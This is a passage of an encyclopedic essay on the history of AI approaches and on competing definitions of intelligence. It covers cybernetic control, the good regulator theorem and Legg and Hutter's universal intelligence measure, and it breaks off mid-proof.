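# Whether AGI research repeats the mistakes of earlier AI, and what intelligence should be taken to mean

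## The two questions and the earlier approaches to AI they refer to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine whose intelligence is not confined to one kind of task, though researchers disagree about the exact criterion. Several large companies now openly pursue AGI, and critics say they are repeating mistakes from earlier artificial intelligence (AI) research: equating intelligence with the tasks they can solve, taking early success as a sign that the goal is near, relying on human knowledge, or training machines on reward much as behaviourist psychologists trained animals.

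The two questions are whether AGI research repeats the mistakes of earlier AI and what "intelligence" should mean. The answer to the first depends on the second, because a research programme can only go wrong relative to what its researchers are trying to build. For example, a chess program that beats every human player is a success if intelligence means skill at hard problems, but it is nearly irrelevant if intelligence means the ability to pick up an unfamiliar game.

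The AI researcher Pei Wang examines this dependence in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which separates a dictionary definition, which summarises how people use a word, from a working definition, which sets the objective of a project. The dictionary definition of AI is easy to give, since it is whatever AI researchers have been doing, but nobody could build anything from it. Wang argues that even researchers who consider the discussion a waste of time have a working definition, which shows in the systems they build and the tests they accept. He borrows four requirements for a good working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: it should stay close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. These requirements conflict, and Wang concedes that researchers weigh them subjectively.

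He also gives a compact way to see how definitions diverge. Describe any agent by the percepts $P$ it receives, the internal states $S$ it passes through and the actions $A$ it takes, and write $H$ for a human and $C$ for a computer. A definition of intelligence then states in what respect $C$ has to resemble $H$. Someone who thinks that only a faithful simulation of the brain will do asks for all of

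$$P_C \approx P_H, \quad S_C \approx S_H, \quad A_C \approx A_H.$$

Someone who cares only about behaviour drops the condition on $S$ and has no particular reason to study neurons. That person and someone who keeps the condition could each call the other's research programme a mistake, and no experiment alone would settle the disagreement.

### The approaches that critics invoke

Cybernetics came before AI had a name. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener tried to design an automatic anti-aircraft weapon. He never got it to work, but the attempt led him to announce a new science that joined biology to information theory, as the Los Angeles Review of Books recounts in *The Cybernetics Moment by Ronald R. Kline*. Cyberneticians thought intelligent behaviour depended on feedback, which means using the gap between a goal and the present state to correct the next action.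 The movement ended without a decisive refutation. Peter Levine writes in *the age of cybernetics* that the word faded after about 1956 as its community split into separate disciplines, including computer science.

The summer workshop at Dartmouth College from which AI takes its name also took place in 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (written in August 1955, reprinted in 2006), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and colleagues based the plan on the conjecture that "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" could be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They thought ten carefully selected people could make a significant advance on at least one of the problems in a summer, and that the main obstacle was a shortage of good programs, not of computing power. Their wide list of topics included language,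 abstraction, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018) that the proposal gave no account of intelligence. The field's founders later supplied several, and Wang quotes two that set different targets. Minsky usually took intelligence to mean the ability to solve hard problems, while Allen Newell and Herbert Simon asked for behaviour that suits a system's ends and adapts to its environment.

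Most of the founders settled on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit symbols and manipulates them using rules and search. They took intelligence to be this kind of reasoning, a view Newell and Simon codified as the physical symbol system hypothesis. Their General Problem Solver, an early and ambitious symbolic program, broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi but did not learn from them.

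Symbolic AI lost ground for at least two reasons. One was that its central problems proved computationally hard. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian Thomas Haigh describes how researchers applied the new theory of computational complexity and found that the key problems in planning, learning and reasoning were mostly "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that nobody knew a method for solving them whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. The other was that the programs did not connect their symbols to the things they stood for. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I, How We Got Here*, Brooks takes a program that stores the fact that every cat is a mammal and replaces "cat" with g0537 and "mammal" with g0083. The program works as before, because it only checks whether two symbols are the same, and the people who read its output connect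 the symbols to actual cats.

Neural networks were a rival approach from the start. Their advocates took intelligence to be something a machine learns by adjusting the connections between simple units, without anyone writing down the rules. Minsky himself wrote his doctoral thesis on such networks in 1954 but dropped them within two years. Frank Rosenblatt published results from his perceptron, a machine modelled on a single neuron, in 1960. In 1969, Minsky and Seymour Papert described in *Perceptrons* what a single perceptron could not learn. No one yet had a practical way to train several layers of perceptrons, so most researchers then stopped working on neural networks.

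Expert systems grew out of symbolic AI in the 1970s and became an industry in the 1980s. By then, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), the field had shifted its focus from powerful reasoning to representing knowledge. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the approach's main promoter, thought that expertise was mostly knowing the right rules and that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional. Companies lost interest when they found that they had to hire new experts to maintain systems meant to replace scarce experts.

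Brooks's own approach, behaviour-based robotics, dates from a paper he wrote in 1985. He and his allies held that intelligence arises from the direct interaction of perception and action in a body, without a detailed internal model of the world. The approach has not quite lost favour. Brooks counts more than 20 million household robots descended from this work, and many video games use its methods. But he admits that its researchers did not reach their early scientific goals. In 2018 they still could not simulate much of the behaviour of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons whose wiring biologists have mapped completely.

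Deep learning returns to the earlier idea of neural networks, with more layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ by weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, adds the products and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1, often with the function $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Training changes the weights. Backpropagation, the technique that made training work for more than one layer, passes the error at the output backwards through the network, so that each weight changes according to how much it affected the error. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams re-established the field with it in 1986. Most researchers gave up on neural networks again about a decade later, and the approach became popular only in the 2010s. Its practitioners thought that intelligence depended on learning useful representations from large amounts of data.

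But the usual method in those years was limited because people had to label the data, often millions of images. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of symbolic AI, had already objected to this reliance on people in 1992. In a passage that digikar99 quotes in *Summarizing 20th century discussions*, he argues that the person who decides which examples are good supplies the intelligence, so networks depend on humans almost as much as symbolic programs do. Like current critics, he was arguing that a newer approach to AI repeated a mistake of an earlier one.

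Deep learning stayed in favour after that, but researchers changed what they trained the networks on. In the approach now accused of repeating earlier AI's mistakes, a large language model (LLM) first learns to predict text, which needs no labels. Developers then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour that earns a numerical reward more likely. The developers give different definitions of intelligence, so it is hard to attribute a single view to them, but what they build and measure suggests something like broad competence at tasks that people find useful or difficult.

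### AI winters

An AI winter, a play on "nuclear winter", is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply, typically after high expectations. In a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which large government projects fail, every start-up folds, money for AI disappears and everybody hurriedly renames their research. He did not think this likely, but much of it had happened by the end of the decade. DARPA, the American defence research agency, abandoned its flagship autonomous vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market for expert systems collapsed. In a count of English-language books that Haigh uses, the phrase "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often by 2010 as at its peak.

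Many accounts add an earlier winter, from about 1974 to 1980, and blame it on a damning 1973 British report by the mathematician James Lighthill. Haigh disputes this. Membership of the main American special interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. This is good evidence that interest grew, but weaker evidence about funding, and Haigh accepts that the most visible laboratories may well have suffered. Most likely, a few elite groups struggled in the 1970s while the rest of the field grew.

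An AI winter alone does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because funding can fall for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research. Haigh notes that in the 1970s Congress barred the defence agency from paying for research without direct military relevance, and that general budget cuts contributed to the decline of the 1980s.

### Where the name "AGI" comes from

The winters help to explain why some researchers wanted a new name. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection of papers on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their provisional title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew was too controversial. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts that he asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel disliked the obvious competitor, "strong AI", because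 its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built things like a champion chess computer, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" kept the link with AI and recalled the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the term in a 1997 article.

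In *Artificial General Intelligence*, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) presented the term as a name for existing work that lacked one. Their introductory chapter contrasts it with "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence in one specialised area such as chess or medical diagnosis. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel held that general intelligence had been the field's original focus and that most researchers had given it up as too hard. They also doubted that solving narrow problems one at a time would produce a general solution, since the best way to build one mental ability in isolation may differ greatly from the best way to build it into a whole mind.

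Brooks agrees that AI originally aimed at general intelligence but disagrees that the field abandoned that aim. He wrote in 2018 that general intelligence had always been the goal, and that people working on small problems were working on parts of it. He thought the new name misled journalists into treating a very old effort as a new one. He also noted how small the AGI community was, with its journal having published 47 papers in about ten years. That remark is out of date now that leading AI companies state AGI as their aim, but his historical point still matters to whether AGI research repeats earlier mistakes. If mainstream AI was pursuing general intelligence all along, its record is also AGI's record, but if most of the field had turned to other things, we can learn little about AGI from some of its failures.

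### A test for repeated mistakes

Critics rarely spell out what would count as repeating a mistake. The test applied to each charge in later sections is this reference's own device, not one from the literature, and it consists of three questions:

1. Was the practice an error at the time?
2. Do AGI researchers do the same thing now?
3. Does it have the same consequence now?

A charge of repetition holds only if the answer to all of these questions is yes. It must also specify whether the mistake lies in the forecast, the method or the goal. Roger Schank gave an example of a wrong forecast at the 1984 panel, where he recalled telling a sceptical colleague ten years earlier that he could solve his chosen problems in ten years. He had not solved them. Expecting a single layer of perceptrons to learn what only several layers can is an example of a wrong method. Schank's greatest fear on the panel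 was a wrong goal, and he warned newcomers against thinking that a doctorate meant building another expert system. Critics can easily confuse these kinds of mistake. Schank's missed deadline shows that he misjudged the difficulty, but not that his methods could never have worked.

A case from the 1980s shows how the test works. In her 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich dismissed neural networks in two sentences, saying that no attempt to build a learning program from a random network had met with any success. If a critic had used that record three years later to accuse Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams of repeating Rosenblatt's mistake, the critic could have pointed to an error of method, because the single perceptron did have real limits. But the charge would have failed because researchers were no longer doing the same thing. The new networks had several layers and a way to train them. The answer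 to the question about consequences depends on when it is asked. A critic who asked it in the late 1990s, when most researchers were leaving the field again, might have felt vindicated but would have looked badly wrong by 2015.

Japan's Fifth Generation project of the 1980s, a large state effort to build a new kind of intelligent computer, missed its aims. Pennachin and Goertzel think that much of the field wrongly concluded from this that nobody should try to build an integrated general intelligence. They believe the goal was sound and the project failed because its engineering was not based on a theory of how the mind works. On this view, AGI researchers can share the project's ambition without repeating its mistake.

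## Intelligence as control

One of the oldest working definitions of intelligence comes from cybernetics, which treats it as skill at control. Control means using feedback to keep a variable near a target value despite disturbances. On this view, a bacterium swimming towards food and a person carrying a full cup across a room are both exercising control, with very different amounts of skill. If that is right, the founders of AI chose the wrong method when they started with puzzles and proofs, and companies that start with text may be repeating the mistake.

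### How a feedback loop works

A feedback loop connects a target $r$, a perception $p$ of the variable that matters, the error $r - p$, an action, and a disturbance $d$ that also affects the variable. The simplest controller makes its action proportional to the error:

$$\text{action} = G(r - p), \qquad p = \text{action} + d.$$

The number $G$ is the gain, or how strongly the controller reacts. Suppose that $p$ is the temperature of a room, $d$ is the temperature outside, and the action is the number of degrees that a heater adds. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

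$$p = \frac{Gr + d}{1 + G}.$$

With a target of $r = 20$ and a gain of $G = 50$, the room settles at 19.41 degrees when it is $-10$ outside and at 19.80 degrees when it is $+10$. A 20-degree change outdoors therefore changes the room temperature by about 0.4 degrees. A heater that always added 20 degrees would leave the room at 10 degrees in the first case and 30 in the second.

The controller does this without predicting or even measuring the weather. It adds 29.4 degrees on the cold day and 9.8 on the mild day only because the error is slightly larger on the cold day. An observer who doesn't know about the controller would see the heating triple while the room temperature barely changes, and could wrongly conclude that the heater has no effect on the room.

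The room never quite reaches 20 degrees, because with no error there would be no heating. A controller that also adds up its past errors can remove the remaining gap if the disturbance is constant, but it still responds only after an error occurs. A higher gain also shrinks the gap, but it is dangerous if there is a delay. If the heater reacts at each step to the temperature one step earlier, a gain of 50 multiplies any deviation by $-50$ at each step, and the temperature swings between extremes. Engineers avoid this by letting the action change only a little at each step, or by predicting the variable's future value.

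### Wiener and Ashby

Wiener's wartime work on anti-aircraft guns, which could overshoot and oscillate, led him to ask whether people have the same problem. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he recalls that he and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was a disorder in which patients do this when reaching for a pencil. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. The disorder, called purpose tremor, often follows an injury to the cerebellum. This suggests that voluntary movement relies on feedback, but it doesn't show that reasoning does.

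*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) argued that feedback explains purpose. A torpedo that homes in on its target has a purpose in this sense because the remaining distance to the target guides what it does next. This explanation doesn't require a future event to cause a present one. The paper also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. A cat chasing a mouse, for example, runs towards the mouse's predicted position instead of its current one.

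W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, wanted to know how a controller could acquire the right connections. His homeostat of 1948 had four units, each with a magnetic needle whose position determined the current it sent to the other units. When a needle went past a limit, a switch moved that unit at random to another of its 25 settings. This continued until the machine reached a combination, out of 390,625, that kept the needles near the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection, the homeostat would find a new combination that worked. It therefore had one feedback loop that corrected the needles and a second that changed the first when it failed.

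Random search works for four units but not for a brain. Suppose a system needs 1,000 parts to be right, and each has an even chance of being right on any trial. If all of them have to be right at once, the search takes about $2^{1000}$ trials on average, a number with more than 300 digits. If the system can keep each part that works and go on to the next, the search takes about 2,000 trials. Ashby concluded that a large system can adapt only if its parts are partly independent.

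He also put a limit on what any controller can achieve, the law of requisite variety, which he summed up as "only variety can destroy variety". Suppose that a system faces $D$ possible disturbances and has $R$ possible responses, and that under any single response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Then the number of different outcomes is at least

$$\frac{D}{R}.$$

With 3 responses to 12 disturbances, a controller can reduce the possible outcomes to 4 at best, and it would need 12 responses to guarantee a single outcome. The law specifies how many responses a controller needs, but not how it finds the right ones.

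### Powers and the control of perception

William Powers, a control engineer who turned to psychology, extended the idea to all human behaviour in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that people vary what they do to keep what they perceive near a target. Someone who wants the sun out of their eyes may move left one time and right another after the same movement of a window shade. These responses look inconsistent to a psychologist who records only the shade and the response, but they make sense once the psychologist knows what the person is trying to keep constant. This suggests an experiment in which the psychologist pushes on a variable. If it hardly moves although nothing is holding it in place, something is probably controlling it.

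Powers arranged the loops in a hierarchy. The lowest loops control quantities like the tension in a muscle. Each higher loop sets the targets of the loops beneath it, so a person can decide to bend a wrist without working out what each muscle has to do. He proposed about nine levels, with walking to a place in the middle and moral principles near the top. Higher loops have to work more slowly because they depend on how lower perceptions change over time. The theory also gives an account of inner conflict. If one loop's target is being agreeable and another's is standing up for oneself, each creates an error for the other, and the person gets stuck between the two.

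The lower levels fit fairly well with what physiologists know about the nervous system. The upper ones are much more speculative, and Powers gave little evidence for them. *The Atom of Intelligence*, an essay from 2023, starts lower, with the single cell. It treats metabolism as a cell's control of its inside and behaviour as its control of the outside, and holds that organisms, brains and societies are built from such loops nested in larger ones. But the essay acknowledges that a theory of how small control systems combine into larger ones is still needed. Without one, the claim that mathematics is built from the same loops that regulate body temperature is a research programme that doesn't yet explain how mathematics arises.

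### Does a controller need a model?

The heater above keeps a room warm without representing the weather, which seems to contradict the best-known theorem in cybernetics. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) concluded that successful control requires making a model, and that the brain must therefore model its environment. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents this result as a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, because the controller must resemble the system as well as have enough responses.

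The theorem itself is more modest. Let $S$ be the events in the system, $R$ the regulator's responses and $Z$ the outcomes, where each pair of an event and a response produces one outcome. Conant and Ashby measure success by how predictable the outcomes are, using the entropy

$$H(Z) = -\sum_{z} p(z) \log p(z),$$

which is zero if the outcome is always the same. An optimal regulator makes $H(Z)$ as small as possible. Suppose that such a regulator sometimes answers the same event $s$ with two responses that lead to different outcomes. It could then shift some probability from one response to the other so that the two outcomes became more unequal in probability. This would lower the entropy, which contradicts the assumption that the regulator was optimal. So every response it makes to $s$ must lead to the same outcome, and it loses nothing by always choosing just one of them. The simplest optimal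 regulator therefore follows a function

$$h: S \to R$$

that assigns one response to each event.

Conant and Ashby call this function a model, though most people would call it a rule for responding. A rule like "if it rains, take an umbrella" is a function from weather to actions, but it doesn't describe how weather works. If the same response is best whatever the system does, $h$ is constant and the "model" contains no information about the system. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that other regulators can do equally well without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex.

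John Wentworth said the good regulator paper had "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper", a remark quoted in *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he finds that an information bottleneck does force a controller to build a model. Suppose a controller has to store what it observes in a limited memory before it learns which task it faces. It can't store a response because it doesn't yet know which one it will need, so its best option is to store what the observations reveal about the system. This seems closer to what people mean by understanding something, and it suggests that models matter most to a controller with many possible tasks.

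Brooks built robots without such models. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that for simple kinds of intelligence, a robot does better to use the world as its own model, looking again whenever it needs to know something. He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensing to action. The lowest layer of an early robot kept it from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places. A higher layer could override a lower one, whereas higher levels in Powers's hierarchy set targets for lower ones.

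A later robot called Herbert collected drink cans from offices. The part that found a can drove the robot up to it but sent no signal to the arm that a can was there. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers. No part of Herbert contained a plan to fetch a can, though an observer might have described one.

Brooks supported the approach by arguing that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move and sense their surroundings well, but very little time after that to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning is fairly simple once a creature can act in the world, so AI should have started with perception and movement rather than symbolic reasoning. The inference is weak, because a step that evolution took quickly may still be hard for engineers. Computers beat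 people at chess long before robots could tidy a room, but this shows only that the two kinds of difficulty differ. David Kirsh replied in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* (1991) that a surprising amount of behaviour needs no concepts, but that a creature can go only so far without them. The record so far supports Kirsh, since Brooks's methods have not led to the higher abilities that were expected to follow.

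Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, show how robots like these can be consistent with a theorem about models. They describe an agent with internal states $x$ in an environment with states $y$, and call the agent a good regulator if there is a non-empty set $K$ of pairs $(x, y)$ that are all acceptable and from which the combined system never leaves. They then define

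$$\psi(x) = \{\, y : (x, y) \in K \,\}$$

and interpret $\psi(x)$ as what the agent believes about its environment when it is in state $x$. For example, if a thermostat in its "heating" state only ever occurs with room temperatures between 19 and 21 degrees, an observer can attribute to it the belief that the room is somewhere in that range. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as the agent acts and receives new input. They may become vaguer than the evidence allows, but they never rule out the true state.

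This holds for every good regulator, even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, and Virgo and colleagues call such a model trivial. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They also stress that the observer chooses the goal and the interpretation, so the model depends on the observer as well as the system. The theorem therefore can't be used to decide whether Herbert was intelligent. The question becomes how much a system's states depend on what it has encountered, and there is no agreed measure of this yet.

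Engineers also point out that a device can work without containing the knowledge used to design it. The designer of a car's cruise control needs a model of how the engine responds to the accelerator, but the finished device may contain only a few numbers chosen using that model. Evolution can likewise give an animal a response that works without the animal understanding why.

### Prediction as a means of control

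Conant and Ashby called the simple feedback loop primitive because an error has to occur before the loop can correct it. They contrasted it with control that responds to the cause of the disturbance. In their example, when a cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body reacts before the blood can cool.

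A predictive controller that measures the outside temperature can set the heater's action to $r - d$, which is 30 degrees on the cold day, and bring the room to exactly 20. If the heater has worn out and delivers only 90% of that action, it provides 27 degrees and the room reaches only 17. The feedback controller holds the room at about 19.35 with the same worn heater. Prediction works better than feedback when the model is right but is less safe when the model is wrong, so a capable system needs both.

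*Intelligent Behaviour as Adaptive Control Guided by Accurate Prediction* (2025) defines intelligence by combining control with prediction. It starts from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch, either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it come true. On this theory, a target temperature is a kind of prediction that the body works to fulfil. Predicting further ahead lets an animal try out actions in its head and save the energy of trying them physically. In the article, accurate predictions are both right on average and specific. A prediction that food is "somewhere in the forest" may be true, but it is too vague to be of much use to a hungry animal.

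The article's main addition is "re-concretisation", which means fitting an abstract lesson to the details of a new situation. For example, a crow that hides food under leaves in a forest has to use something else on a riverbank. The article argues that animals do this well because their bodies give them constant feedback, and that LLMs do it badly because they learn from fixed data, produce an output and then remain inert. This extends to LLMs Brooks's criticism that AI researchers leave out the body. But the article offers this explanation as a working hypothesis and reports no experiment that separates the lack of a body from other possible causes, such as too little relevant data. Its description of LLMs also fits a model that acts, gets feedback and tries again less well than one that only answers and stops.

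Another recent version defines intelligence as the adaptive control of energy through information. A wildfire releases far more energy than a mathematician but doesn't direct it, so it isn't intelligent by this definition. The full definition also requires a system to preserve or expand its future options, as a squirrel does by storing nuts. It usefully separates how well a system chooses actions from how many resources it can direct, so giving a model a budget and internet access may make it more effective without making it cleverer. However, it offers no way to measure how well a system chooses actions, which is what most people mean by intelligence.

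### Testing the definition

The standard objection to defining intelligence as control is that a thermostat would count as intelligent, since it has a target, a perception and an action. Most defenders accept this and reply that intelligence comes in degrees, of which a thermostat has very little. The law of requisite variety seems to offer a way to measure those degrees, by counting the disturbances that a system can counteract. But a system can score highly on this measure just by repeating one simple mechanism. A building with 1,000 separate thermostats can respond in $2^{1000}$ different ways to the pattern of cold rooms, and nobody considers it highly intelligent.

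A guided missile makes the problem harder because it is good at something difficult. It follows a fast target that is trying to escape, and it may aim ahead of the target, as the cat does with the mouse. Defenders of the control view can answer that the missile does this for only one kind of goal in one kind of situation, and that breadth matters most. This is plausible, but it changes the definition. If intelligence depends mainly on breadth, the view comes close to Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure, which is based on reaching goals in many environments, and feedback becomes just one way of reaching them.

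The bacterium *E. coli* is broader than the missile in some respects, since it feeds, repairs itself and reproduces. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with that of a few seconds ago. If the concentration is rising, it keeps swimming, and if not, it tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Its receptors adjust to the prevailing level, so this works whether food is plentiful or scarce. Yet evolution fixed the rule, and a single bacterium has hardly any ability to learn that an unfamiliar chemical means food. Critics conclude that control can be excellent without any learning, and that a definition of intelligence is incomplete if it ignores the difference between the two.

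The best reply uses Ashby's second loop, in which a system treats its own performance as the variable to control and changes its own rules when that performance is poor. The homeostat did this blindly. Powers thought that people do it too, by reorganising their loops when basic needs go unmet. A student who notices that rereading isn't helping and starts testing herself does it with more insight. All of these are still control, so the defender can keep the definition. But the reply gives learning a special importance that the definition alone doesn't explain, and Wang's definition, which puts adaptation at the centre, accounts for that importance more directly. The two views differ on an imaginary controller that evolution or an engineer has equipped in advance for every possible disturbance, so that it never needs to learn anything. On the control view, it must count as supremely intelligent.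 Someone who identifies intelligence with learning would attribute the intelligence to evolution or the engineer instead.

Conversely, someone can be intelligent without controlling anything outside herself. Suppose that a paralysed mathematician can't move or communicate but finds a proof in her head. It would be absurd to deny her intelligence. One reply is that she would control a great deal if she could move. That is true, but it makes intelligence the ability behind control, which is not quite the same as control. Another reply is that she controls her own thoughts, since she has a target, notices a gap in the argument and revises it. This is a good description of checking a proof but a weaker one of finding it, because she has no way to tell how far she is from an idea she hasn't had yet.

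That second reply also affects whether an LLM that only answers questions counts as a controller. Its training was a feedback loop, since backpropagation used errors to change its weights, but the training procedure was the controller, and the loop ended when the weights were fixed. *The Atom of Intelligence* describes language as behaviour that people use to try to influence others. A person explaining something watches the listener's face and tries again, but a model that answers once gets no such feedback. However, each word the model writes becomes part of its input, so a model that reasons at length can find and correct a mistake in an earlier line. If correcting one's own thoughts is enough to count the mathematician as a controller, it is hard to deny that the model is one just because it has no body.

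A defender could still say that the mathematician's thoughts matter to her because she has a living body to maintain, and that a model has no such needs. This would separate the two cases, but it adds a requirement of life or needs to a definition that was supposed to cover machines as well as animals. The thermostat wouldn't meet that requirement either. The difference between the model and the mathematician also shrinks if someone connects the same model to software that runs its programs and returns the error messages. The model then acts, perceives the result and corrects what it did, which is an ordinary feedback loop even though its weights haven't changed.

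## Intelligence as reaching goals in many environments

Testing an agent in many situations and combining its results is one way to give the control view the breadth that a guided missile lacks. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into the statement that intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They then wrote this as an equation.

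### How the measure works

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. This is a feedback loop like those in control theory, but a thermostat's designer builds in the target, whereas this agent has to find out what brings reward. Legg and Hutter thus rely on something like the reward hypothesis, the claim that a single number can express any goal.

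One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times out of ten, two heads come up 81% of the time, and a good agent will learn to guess two instead.

The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu).$$

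Here $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, based on everything that has happened so far. Each $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer program could calculate (including the probabilities of random events) and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the expected total reward from following $\pi$ in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

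The cap on total reward means that Legg and Hutter did not have to choose how much weight to give later rewards. Which agent is better can depend on that weight. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn. The first is ahead by 90 to 36 after 100 turns but behind by 900 to 936 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter did not want intelligence to depend on a number they had to pick, and with the cap, the rewards each environment gives determine the weight instead.

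Because $E$ is infinite, its members can't all have the same weight, so each environment is given the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Legg and Hutter chose these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an IQ test should answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also fits and gives 58. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well on average only if simple environments count for more, so each additional bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that is complex in this sense can still be very easy, for example if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

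The sum runs over all computable environments, but suppose there are only three, A, B and C, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6. Their weights are then 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A specialist scores 1 in A and 0 in B and C, and a generalist scores 0.6 in all three. In the last column of the table, A and C swap complexities.

| Agent | Scores in A, B, C | $\Upsilon$ if $K$ = 2, 4, 6 | $\Upsilon$ if $K$ = 6, 4, 2 |
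|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 1, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| Generalist | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

The specialist wins at first because the one environment it does well in happens to be the simplest. After the swap it loses badly, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter expect real specialists to do poorly, because their skills tend to lie in complex environments, which carry little weight. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, excels at chess but can do nothing else. They rank it below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how much reward followed each action after each observation, usually picks the best action so far, and tries a random one 10% of the time. A learner that also remembers its previous moves does better, since it can discover, for instance, that alternating between two actions earns a reward. Looking ahead also helps. In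 an environment modelled on a playground slide, climbing earns nothing but the ride down earns 16 times what resting at the bottom would, so an agent that considers only its next reward climbs only by accident. These rankings match most people's intuitions, though Legg and Hutter argue for them informally and do not calculate any scores.

### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had described before the measure existed. AIXI starts by giving every computable environment a probability in proportion to its weight. In the toy case, the weights are in the ratio 16 : 4 : 1, so it would start with probabilities of about 76% for A, 19% for B and 5% for C. If it then saw something that never happens in A but always happens in B and C, it would rule out A and raise B to 80% and C to 20%. Before each action, it considers every possible future, weights each by these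 probabilities, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

AIXI scores highest because it uses the same weights as the measure. $\Upsilon$ is in effect the reward an agent can expect in an environment drawn at random according to those weights, and AIXI maximises this expected reward. It can therefore still be unlucky in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a game in which a man offers you twenty banknotes, one at a time. He gives you each note if you say yes, but will shoot you if you say yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no to that one and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, because for them intelligence means choosing what is likely to succeed on the evidence available.

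Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the weights it needs. It is mainly useful as an ideal against which to compare practical agents.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Something like the swap in the toy case can happen in the real measure, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe the game in a few bits, while a language without one needs many lines to state the rules. Legg and Hutter therefore have to fix a reference machine, an idealised computer on which all the programs run.

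The choice of machine matters little for measuring complexity alone. Any such machine can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing machines raises $K$ by at most the length of the translator. But $K$ is an exponent in the intelligence measure, so a difference of 4 bits changes a weight by a factor of 16, which was enough to reverse the ranking above. A difference of 100 bits changes it by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter recognized in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

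Eight years later, Hutter helped to show how large the effect can be. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". One of their proofs is short. Take an AIXI built on some machine and let $a$ be its first action. Now define an environment that gives no reward ever again to an agent that starts with $a$, and the full reward forever to an agent that starts with anything else. This environment is computable, so there is a second reference machine on which it has a weight of $1 - \varepsilon$, with all the other environments sharing the remaining $\varepsilon$. Measured on that machine,

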